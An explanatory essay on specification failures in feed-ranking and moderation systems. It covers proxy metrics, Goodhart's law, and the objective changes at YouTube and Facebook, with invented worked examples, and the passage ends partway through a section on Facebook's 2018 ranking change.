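# Specification failures in recommender and content-moderation systems

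## What counts as a specification failure, and how these systems are specified

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each person sees, and in what order. Content-moderation systems look for material that breaks a platform's rules, then remove it, hide it or pass it to a human reviewer. Billions of items go through these systems, so instead of writing out by hand what to do with each one, engineers choose something measurable, such as the chance that a user will click or that a reviewer would label a comment abusive, and train a model (a program fitted to past examples) to predict it. This measure is a proxy for something that people care about but cannot easily measure at that scale, such as whether the user will be glad to have watched or whether the comment harms anyone.

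A specification failure occurs when the system does well on the proxy but badly on the purpose behind it. Writers on AI safety often speak of specification gaming, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes as an AI following the letter of its instructions but not the intent. "Gaming" suggests cunning, but a feed can fail this way without any. The term "functional misalignment" fits better. Lerman (2026) uses it in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* for systems that perform as designed but optimise signals that diverge from what people want, need or value.

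Suppose a site can put one of two videos at the top of a page. The first has a misleading title. Of every 100 people who see it listed, 20 click and 10% of those are satisfied, which makes 2 satisfied viewers. The second is a good video with a plain title. Of every 100 who see it, 8 click and 90% of those are satisfied, which makes 7.2 satisfied viewers. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video on top, though ranking by satisfied viewers would put the good one there.

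### Three neighbouring problems

Suppose instead that the site ranks by predicted satisfaction, and the model estimates that the misleading video will satisfy 9 people in 100 when the true figure is 2. This is a prediction error, because the target is right but the model's estimate is wrong, and more data or a better model would help. Under click ranking, a better model would, if anything, make things worse, because a perfect click predictor would always put the misleading video first, while a poor one would sometimes put the good video first. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) makes the same point about shops, where a perfect prediction that a customer wants an item has little value to the company if the customer would have bought it anyway.

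Failures on unfamiliar inputs also differ from specification failures because the target is sound. A satisfaction model trained on cookery and football may do badly with footage from the first week of a war because nothing in its training data resembled it. The two kinds of failure can overlap, since a system that pushes hard on a proxy can reach situations its training data don't cover. But the usual repair for unfamiliar inputs, training on the new material, would not fix the click-ranking site.

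Specification failures are harder to separate from conflicts of interest. If the site earns money per click, its managers may know about the 2 and the 7.2 and rank by clicks anyway. The system then does what the company wants but not what its users want, so no engineer has mis-specified anything, and the remedy lies in competition, law or public embarrassment. Most companies want revenue now and users who still like the product next year, so both diagnoses partly apply. A rough test is what the company does once somebody shows it the gap. If it changes the objective at some cost to itself, it probably wanted something other than what the objective rewarded, whereas keeping the objective moves the case towards a conflict of interest, whatever the company first intended.

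Whether a system's objective is a failure therefore depends on whose purpose is the standard. Jannach and Bauer illustrate this with a hotel-booking site. The traveller wants an acceptable price near the city centre. The hotel chain wants its hotels recommended even when they are a poor match, and perhaps wants to fill its emptier ones. The booking site wants commission, and wants both the traveller and the chain to come back. A ranking that favours high-commission hotels may succeed for the site this quarter but fail the traveller. Society also has a stake, since a feed can satisfy its users and its owner while leaving the public worse informed. The same measured result can count as a failure by the user's standard and as working as intended by the company's, and people who argue about feeds often disagree over the standard rather than the facts.

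### How a feed is built

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to describe because it has published much of its code. According to X (2026), the "For You" feed starts by gathering recent posts by accounts the user follows, along with posts from everyone else that a similarity search matches to the user's past behaviour. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, muted keywords and blocked authors. This stage has to be fast rather than exact. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on how the major platforms rank content, puts the number of candidates that typically remain at a few hundred. This stage already relies on a proxy, because it treats following an account, or having lingered on similar posts, as a sign that the user wants to see a post.

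Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, dwelling on the post and following its author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which traces a post through an earlier version of the code, calls each of these predictions a "head". The recorded actions are commonly called engagement, and they are the most important proxy, since an action stands for a benefit to the person who takes it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that companies use engagement because it gives feedback on every post in the feed, whereas loyalty and happiness give no usable signal about which post to show a particular person at a particular moment.

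The system then needs one number per post, and gets it from a weighted sum:

score = (weight for action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight for action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Positive actions carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The weights determine how much each kind of action counts relative to the others. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026), a study of X's ranking, gives some of the weights that X disclosed in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Take two invented posts. The first starts an argument, with a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like. It scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. The second is pleasant, with chances of 0.5%, 2% and 25%, and scores about 0.21. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply figure to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the first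 post scores 0.16 and the second 0.17, so the pleasant post now ranks higher even though neither the users nor the predictions have changed.

X still applies the weights in a separate step after its model makes predictions. The weights reflect a judgement about how much a reply is worth compared with a like, which a model cannot learn from records of replies and likes. X writes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system and that its model does "all the heavy lifting", but this is true only of the predictions.

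Re-ranking rules come last. X lowers the score of an author who has already appeared, so that one person does not fill the feed, and removes spam and gore after ranking. These rules partly make up for the formula's lack of a term for the feed as a whole, since it scores each post without reference to the others in the batch. The rules are proxies too, because counting authors is an easy substitute for measuring variety. *Recommended Selves* (2026) separates the core ranking, which combines engagement predictions, from the full ranking, which also uses estimates that an item is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. It quotes earlier researchers as saying that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. That is a fair warning against saying that "the algorithm" only maximises clicks. A critic who blames engagement for an outcome therefore has to show that the engagement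 terms produced it, rather than a rule added later.

Engineers also rely on a proxy when they test changes to the feed. They usually give a new set of weights to a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. If they judge the comparison by session length or return visits, they are checking one proxy with another of the same kind.

### How a moderation classifier is built

A moderation classifier begins with a written policy, such as a ban on attacks against people because of their religion. The policy only approximates the harm it is meant to prevent, since any rule short enough to apply will catch some harmless posts and miss some cruel ones. Reviewers label a sample of posts as violating the policy or not, and they may see a single sentence without the conversation around it. Engineers then train a model on these labels to give each new post a score between 0 and 1.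 The score is roughly the probability that a reviewer working under those conditions would label the post a violation, though people tend to read it as the probability that the post is harmful.

Someone must next choose a threshold. A company might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. Platforms can also demote posts, showing them to fewer people. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, hate speech scores now feed into ranking, which blurs the line between moderation and recommendation. The effect of demotion may not be proportional to its size. In the essay's simulation of a post spreading through a network, a 10% cut in the chance that each user sees the post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. Finally, the user who posted it may appeal, and a second reviewer or model checks the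 post again.

Three measures describe different aspects of how well the system works. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 that break the policy, and the system removes 1,500 posts, 900 of them correctly. Precision, the share of enforcement actions that are correct, is 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. Recall, the share of all violations that the system catches, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The other 600 removals are false positives, permitted posts that the system treated as violations. They make up 40% of removals but only 0.06% of permitted posts, and a company could truthfully publish either figure. Raising the threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall.

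Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to violating content. If the 100 violations that the system missed get 100 views each, out of 100 million views in total, prevalence is 0.01%. If one of them spreads to half a million people, prevalence rises to about 0.5%, while recall does not change. Prevalence is therefore the better measure for a company that wants to limit exposure. But it does not count wrongful removals, so a team can meet a prevalence target by lowering the removal threshold and taking down more innocent posts.

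All three measures treat reviewers' labels as correct. If reviewers mark news footage of an attack as praise for the attackers, a classifier that removes every such clip will have high precision and recall, and the specification failure won't show up in its statistics. Appeals are a partial check, though people who expect to lose may not file one, and the second reviewer generally applies the same policy as the first.

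### When behaviour misreports what people want

Feeds rely on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how revealed preference can mislead even a company whose only motive is to benefit its users. Its opening example is a party where a guest finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

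Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful, forward-looking "system 2", whose preferences they treat as the person's real ones. While the user's interest lasts, each item in a feed is worth v to system 2 on average, and the interest continues after each item with probability q. Time away from the platform is worth W per item. Each item has a probability p of triggering system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding whether to. They call p the moreishness of the content.

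A visit then has two phases. While interest lasts, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once interest has gone the user would like to leave, but consumes a further p/(1 − p) items on impulse and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether. Setting W at 1 and v at 1.6 gives these results:

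| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

Both changes lift the average visit from 5 items to 8. One raises the user's benefit by more than half and the other reduces it to zero, but a company that records only session length cannot tell which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions gives the user zero benefit. If p rises any further, the user quits, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing.

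They also consider content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish, which is probably closer to ordinary life. If the added enjoyment is large enough, engagement and user benefit rise together at first. Benefit then falls as engagement keeps rising, and the point of maximum engagement still gives the user no benefit. Engagement can therefore be a good guide over one range of content and a bad one over the next, even though users consume plenty in both.

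The model is useful here because it leaves out the profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that a well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed by the user's own activity would have the same problem. However, the result shows only that this failure is possible. It assumes that items do not change in character over a session and that people can estimate what a visit will be worth to them, and it includes no measurements of an actual feed. Critics could also dispute whether people's reflective preferences should take priority, since people sometimes disown pleasures that were real. Engagement and user value can diverge even without this inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models an audience in which most people prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content, and finds that optimising for engagement can greatly reduce the value users get when the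 system does not yet know which users prefer which.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law is the general name for the trouble with proxies. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when a government tries to use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms.

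In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the items with the highest proxy values also selects for noise. Posts reach the top of a click ranking partly because people like them and partly through accidents, such as a stray tap or a lucky position on the screen, so they will please users less than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares this to picking a basketball team by height alone. It regards this form as the easiest to overcome, because a statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for the noise.

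The extremal form appears when selection pushes the proxy into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Someone who watches a channel for twenty minutes probably likes it more than someone who watches for two. But someone still watching at four in the morning may be in a different state, and a model fitted to ordinary evening viewing would still treat those hours as a sign of enthusiasm.

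Causal Goodhart effects come from the company's own interventions. User reports, for instance, tend to rise and fall with abuse. If a platform moves the report button three menus deep, reports fall without any drop in abuse, and the number of reports is no longer a good measure of it.

In the adversarial form, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. Spammers misspell banned words, and creators ask viewers to comment "yes" if they agree. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes online advertisements that feature earwax and toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that if 0.1% click on one of these out of morbid curiosity, it counts as a success, and advertisers have learned to supply more of them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a metric for ends they already had from people whose ends the metric created through a payment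 or other reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional form hardly resembles what Goodhart had in mind. Both complaints seem fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that the forms often occur together. The categories are still worth having because they call for different repairs. Better measurement reduces noise, for example, but it will not stop an advertiser who profits from provoking disgust.

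### A test for failure

In a specification failure, the proxy should rise while an independent measure of the purpose stays flat or falls. In the example of the two videos, switching to click ranking raises clicks from 8 to 20 per 100 showings and lowers satisfied viewers from 7.2 to 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts.

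The test requires the proxy to rise because otherwise the system failed at its own objective, and the explanation is more likely a prediction error or a plain bug. If the second measure comes from the same click records as the proxy, it is not independent, and agreement between the two means little. The test also needs a comparison because viewing time can rise for reasons unrelated to the ranking, such as a hard winter. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds, often including a reverse-chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) for comparison. If nobody keeps re-tuning a classifier, its proxy does not rise over time, and the equivalent evidence is a high score against the labels alongside a poor result on the outcome the labels stood for.

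A proxy that benefits users somewhat passes the test, even if another proxy would have benefited them much more. The test also depends on the accuracy of the independent measure, which is usually a survey. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may report the tastes they would like to have.

Researchers seldom run the test. Jannach and Bauer found that over 92% of 117 papers on recommender systems from two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019 relied solely on offline experiments, in which a model predicts ratings or clicks held back from an existing dataset. A system that ranks misleading videos by their true click rates would score very well in such an experiment. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that standard practice has changed little since, and that much of the field still treats a handful of clicks as a record of what people prefer.

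## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has twice changed the main measure behind its recommendations, and each time it publicly explained what was wrong with the old one. Few companies have left such a clear record of replacing one proxy with another. But most of that record comes from YouTube and its engineers, who had an incentive to present each change as progress.

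### From clicks to minutes

According to YouTube's history of its recommender, the site showed everyone the same popular videos in 2008. Personalised suggestions followed, and by early 2012 the system chose them by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. Viewers click before they have seen any of the video, so clicks measure the appeal of the title and the thumbnail (the small preview picture). Creators understood this, and a follow-up post from YouTube gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of the result.

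Clicks had another fault, which was that a recommender could raise its score by wasting people's time. YouTube's history gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising title and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another and finds the same thing. Each disappointing click still counts as a success, so a viewer who finds the match at the fifth attempt produces five times as many clicks as one who finds it at once.

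In March 2012 YouTube made watch time its main measure and kept clicks as a secondary one. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total watch time rose. YouTube also reported a long-term gain in retention, meaning more users kept coming back, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop of platform staff and academics.

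The change to watch time fixed a failure by YouTube's own standard, but it is poor evidence that YouTube would have given up money for its users' sake. The 20% fall in views doesn't help distinguish a specification failure from a conflict of interest, because YouTube had stopped caring about views. The follow-up post says that the average household watched several hours of television a day, that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", and that more watching meant more revenue for its partners.

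*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system a few years later. According to the paper, ranking by click-through rate "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2017). The system instead ranked videos by roughly their expected watch time per impression (each time a video appears on someone's screen). This is the chance of a click multiplied by the average number of minutes watched after a click.

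Take the two invented videos from earlier, one with a misleading title and one good but plainly titled, and add a third, a long quarrel between two internet personalities that most viewers later wish they had skipped. People who click on the three watch for half a minute, 6 minutes and 15 minutes on average. For every 100 impressions:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Satisfied viewers | Minutes watched by satisfied viewers |
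|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Good video, plain title | 8 | 48 | 7.2 | 43.2 |
| Long quarrel | 10 | 150 | 2 | 30 |

Watch time sends the misleading video from first place to last, which is a real repair, but it puts the quarrel on top.

YouTube did not see this as a problem at first. In a follow-up post, it treated more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and said that the system favoured videos that led to longer sessions on the site. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, session length does not show whether people value content or merely fail to stop watching it. Watch time also undervalues short, useful videos, such as a ninety-second guide to fixing a dripping tap. Creators adapted to watch time as they had to clicks. Some padded their videos to collect more minutes, and others trimmed them so that viewers would finish a larger share. YouTube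 told both groups that this might not work.

By 2021 YouTube had changed its view. The engineer who wrote the company's history of its recommender admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and says YouTube does not want viewers to regret the time they spend.

### Asking viewers

YouTube's next measure was "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos that get four or five. The last column of the table roughly shows this measure, which ranks the good video first again. But the measure still counts minutes, so if people watched the quarrel for 22 minutes instead of 15, its two satisfied viewers would contribute 44 minutes and it would return to first place.

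Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict what they would have answered. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how the ranking system predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, separately from satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system then combines these predictions using weights that engineers set by hand (Elfrink, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, 2019).

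The same paper addresses a bias in the click data. People click on a video partly because it is at the top of the list, so a model trained on those clicks learns to favour whatever the previous model put at the top. Zhao and colleagues add a small side network that receives each video's position during training and estimates its effect on clicks, so that the main network can learn how appealing the video is.

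The harder problem is that users who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues studied a large recommender at Google and found that users answered about 2% of the surveys they saw. The response rate rose with satisfaction, so a model trained on the answers would tend to overestimate how satisfied users are.

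The correction divides each answer by the estimated chance that such a user would respond. For example, a survey might go to 5,000 regular viewers, of whom 80% are satisfied and 3% reply, and 5,000 occasional viewers, of whom 40% are satisfied and 1% reply. The 150 replies from regular viewers outnumber the 50 from occasional viewers, so the raw result is 70% satisfied when the true figure is 60%. Counting each regular viewer's reply about 33 times and each occasional viewer's reply 100 times gives the correct 60%. In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying viewing overall, with the largest improvement among users who seldom respond and a slight worsening among those who respond most. *USM* (2024) applies the same method to a video recommender's surveys.

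This only corrects for differences that the model can detect from a user's history and circumstances. If annoyed occasional viewers close the survey while contented ones answer it, the 40% is too high, and giving those answers extra weight doesn't correct the error. YouTube checks the model by comparing its predictions with some survey answers held back from training, but those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

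One platform told the workshop that its predictions of users' survey answers typically correlate at about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still help when a system averages over millions of viewers, but they are weak evidence of what one person will be glad to have watched. Cunningham and colleagues also report that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If that holds for YouTube's star ratings, most watch time counts as valued watch time and the survey changes little. YouTube has experimented with a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", presumably for this reason.

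The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats a question about the video just watched as the most faithful expression of satisfaction, and describes it as capturing the immediate experience. Somebody could honestly give four stars to each of thirty videos and still regret spending the evening on them, so these ratings can miss dissatisfaction with the session as a whole.

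A viewer can also be satisfied by something false, so even perfect satisfaction data would not capture everything YouTube says it wants. YouTube's own example is a person who loves videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The company employs human evaluators to judge whether videos are "authoritative" or "borderline" (close to breaking the rules without doing so), and trains models to extend their judgements to the whole site. It promotes authoritative news and demotes borderline videos, regardless of how satisfied viewers are predicted to be. In 2021 the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow told creators that satisfaction was the system's most important aim "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021).

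### What "long-term satisfaction" means in practice

In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the recommendation system tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranker that YouTube launched on its watch page and later on its homepage and on Shorts, its feed of brief videos. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, replaces the formula that engineers used to tune, and its main reward is "user satisfaction on watches".

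One experiment in the paper is a small example of specification failure. The ranker credits a click with the satisfaction that follows it, minus what the user would have got from YouTube anyway after abandoning the list, perhaps by searching or returning to the homepage. When the engineers removed that subtraction, satisfaction from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%, presumably because the page drew people away from videos they would have liked more.

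The system defines "long-term" satisfaction narrowly, as the sum of satisfaction over a series of watches, with later watches given less weight. It learns from the past few days of behaviour and has no term for what a user thinks of the year's viewing. The first version beat the old formula by 0.21% and a later change added 0.66%, both on YouTube's own satisfaction metric. The paper reports no separate measure of whether viewers were better off.

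### The charge that YouTube led viewers to extreme politics

The best-known accusation against YouTube concerns its political recommendations and comes from a 2018 New York Times essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she had found during the 2016 election that whatever political material she looked for, YouTube recommended something more extreme. She compared the site to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food because its customers keep eating it.

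No single method can establish all four claims needed to prove that this was a specification failure: that the recommender offered people more extreme videos than they were already seeking, that people watched those videos, that their views changed as a result, and that the watch-time objective was the cause.

YouTube denies the charge, arguing that borderline videos are not more engaging on average and that flat-Earth videos get comparatively few views. The average is weak evidence, though, because a personalised recommender can offer such a video only to the few people who will watch it for hours. Another of YouTube's figures gives the critics some support. After the company began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended ones from channels they did not subscribe to. But "borderline" covers fake cancer cures and moon-landing conspiracies as well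 as politics, and people do not necessarily believe what they watch.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) sorted 349 channels into mainstream media, the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "alt-lite" and the white-nationalist "alt-right". Its analysis of more than 72 million comments found that the last three groups increasingly shared an audience, and that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on the milder channels. Some of this evidence dates from the years of watch-time ranking, but it doesn't establish why people moved to alt-right channels. A friend, a web forum or the election could have been the cause. The researchers also collected over 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, none of them based on viewing history. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but alt-right videos were reachable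 only through YouTube's channel recommendations.

In the 2021 paper *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues analyzed the desktop browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience, and their tastes on YouTube matched what they read elsewhere on the web. They found no sign that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing. This is the best evidence available for the years before 2019. But the records omit the recommendations people saw and ignored, so the researchers had to infer the recommender's influence from the order of page visits.

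In a 2023 paper in *Science Advances*, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans in 2020 and what they clicked. Roughly 0.6% of the participants accounted for about four-fifths of the time spent on extremist channels. These viewers tended to already have high levels of racial and gender resentment, and they often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for these channels. The sample had so few heavy viewers that it provides little evidence of how they first became interested.

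None of this shows what someone would have watched without the recommender. A 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined that question with "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that first replayed a real user's viewing history. Some bots then watched the videos the user actually chose next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan content, and the difference was greatest for the histories of heavy partisan viewers. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their slant after about 30 videos, but the homepage changed more slowly.

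Bots can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 human participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They built a video site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on attitudes to policy. However, the exposure was short, and Tufekci was worried about the effects of years of exposure.

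The bot, extension and laboratory studies and the crawl of recommendations by Ribeiro and colleagues all began after YouTube's 2019 changes. Nobody outside the company can run the 2016 recommender again, and published research has no large record of its personalised recommendations. The evidence since 2019 is fairly strong that YouTube does not lead ordinary viewers to extremes. For 2012 to 2018, the panel data count against a mass effect, but a smaller effect on susceptible people remains possible, and YouTube's 70% figure suggests that the old ranking did promote material the company now disowns. None of these studies varied the ranking objective, so they cannot show whether watch time was to blame. YouTube could investigate this because it can vary the objective and has the logs.

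### Is long-term use a fair proxy?

YouTube defends its current approach by arguing that people return to what they value. Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* quotes an employee as saying that the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". A misleading thumbnail can get someone to click, and a cliffhanger can keep them watching for another ten minutes, but viewers who keep feeling cheated will eventually go elsewhere. On this view, how much people use YouTube over months should reflect how much they value it.

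There is some evidence for this. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a company that judged the demotion on the usual schedule would have dropped it. They describe a similar pattern at Facebook, where a random group of users got a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality material. Those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

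Both cases show that long-term use is a better proxy than short-term use, but not that it is a good one. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, a returning user might be getting a great deal from the site or almost nothing. People also come back out of habit, or because the videos they need for work aren't available elsewhere. Retention doesn't measure harm to people who don't use the site.

It is also difficult to rank videos by long-term use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay made the same point about loyalty, and the workshop's participants knew of no agreed way to work out which ranking weights would maximise retention. Engineers can adopt long-term use as a goal, but the system must still choose each video by its predicted short-term effects.

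The defence is easier to make for Netflix, because its customers pay a subscription and can cancel it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) estimates how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds. The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, fitted a model of daily choices to the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. In the model, each title has some appeal to each user, based on what that user has watched before, and gets a bonus if Netflix recommends it. To check the model, they ran an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts.

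In the study's simulations of simpler recommenders, engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular ones to everyone, and by 4% if it used the type of algorithm it had a decade earlier. The study also found that a user to whom Netflix recommends a title is more likely to watch it than an average user to whom it doesn't. About 51% of this gap exists because Netflix picks people who were already inclined towards the title, and 7% comes from the push that a recommendation would give anyone. The remaining 42% arises because the people it picks respond more strongly to a recommendation than others would.

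That last figure is good evidence that the recommender does more than get people to watch whatever it shows them. But it is not yet an estimate of welfare, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about value to users. The model counts a title as watched once somebody has played it for a set number of minutes, whether or not they enjoyed it. The recommendation bonus also combines quite different events in one number. It counts one more title watched when a woman finds a film she will remember for years, and also when a man starts a series because it was there, on a night when he had meant to ring his brother. To value the difference, Netflix would have to find out what the extra viewing replaced and whether people were glad of it afterwards. That would again require surveys, and the results would depend on who answered them.

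## Facebook's 2018 decision to reward comments and reshares

YouTube tried to improve on watch time by asking viewers for their opinions. Facebook also came to doubt time as a measure, but chose to promote conversation between users. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who ran its News Feed (the ranked list of posts on a user's home page), said the company was slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing meaningful interactions between people. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would predict which posts users might want to discuss with friends, such as a friend's request for advice, and rank them higher. Posts from friends and family would rank above those from publishers and businesses.

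Facebook said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares (passing a post on to friends) had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. The two aims were compatible as long as the interactions that kept people active on Facebook were also good for them.

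### Turning "meaningful" into points

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave itself little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, citing an internal note from December 2017, reports that the company based them on a survey and on experiments. The survey asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The experiments gave some posts a few more likes or comments than usual, and Facebook used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

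A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") or a reshare without added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. To be significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures as Metz except for replies to event invitations, which Metz puts at 15 points and Hagey and Horwitz at 5 or 30, depending on the kind of reply. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that reflected how close the people involved were: 0.5 if they merely belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

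Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that until late 2020, even a comment consisting only of a full stop earned 15 points.

Take two invented posts. In the first, a friend announces a new job. In the second, a member of a local group attacks the town's schools, and other members attack him. For every 100 people who see each post:

| Response | Points each | Friend's news: responses | Friend's news: points | Argument: responses | Argument: points |
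|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 8 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Short comment | 15 | 3 | 45 | 4 | 60 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1 | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Total | | 42 | 145 | 36 | 500 |

The friend's post gets more responses, but the argument gets over three times as many points. If its total is halved because the members know each other only through the group, it still gets 250, well above the friend's 145. At the rate for strangers, it would get 150. "Congratulations!" is a short comment, but explaining why somebody is wrong about schools usually takes at least five words.

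These weights did not depend on what a comment said, so an insult counted as much as an offer of help. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that Facebook's research seemed limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook also seems to have departed from its own survey, in which people cared more about who responded to them than about how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with an added sentence as much weight as the highest-weighted kind of comment.

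### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the measures Facebook usually watched. In August 2018 tests, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. A research note from November 2019, quoted by Metz, credits MSI with increases in revenue and in the time people spent looking at their feeds, so the drop in time spent may have been small or brief.

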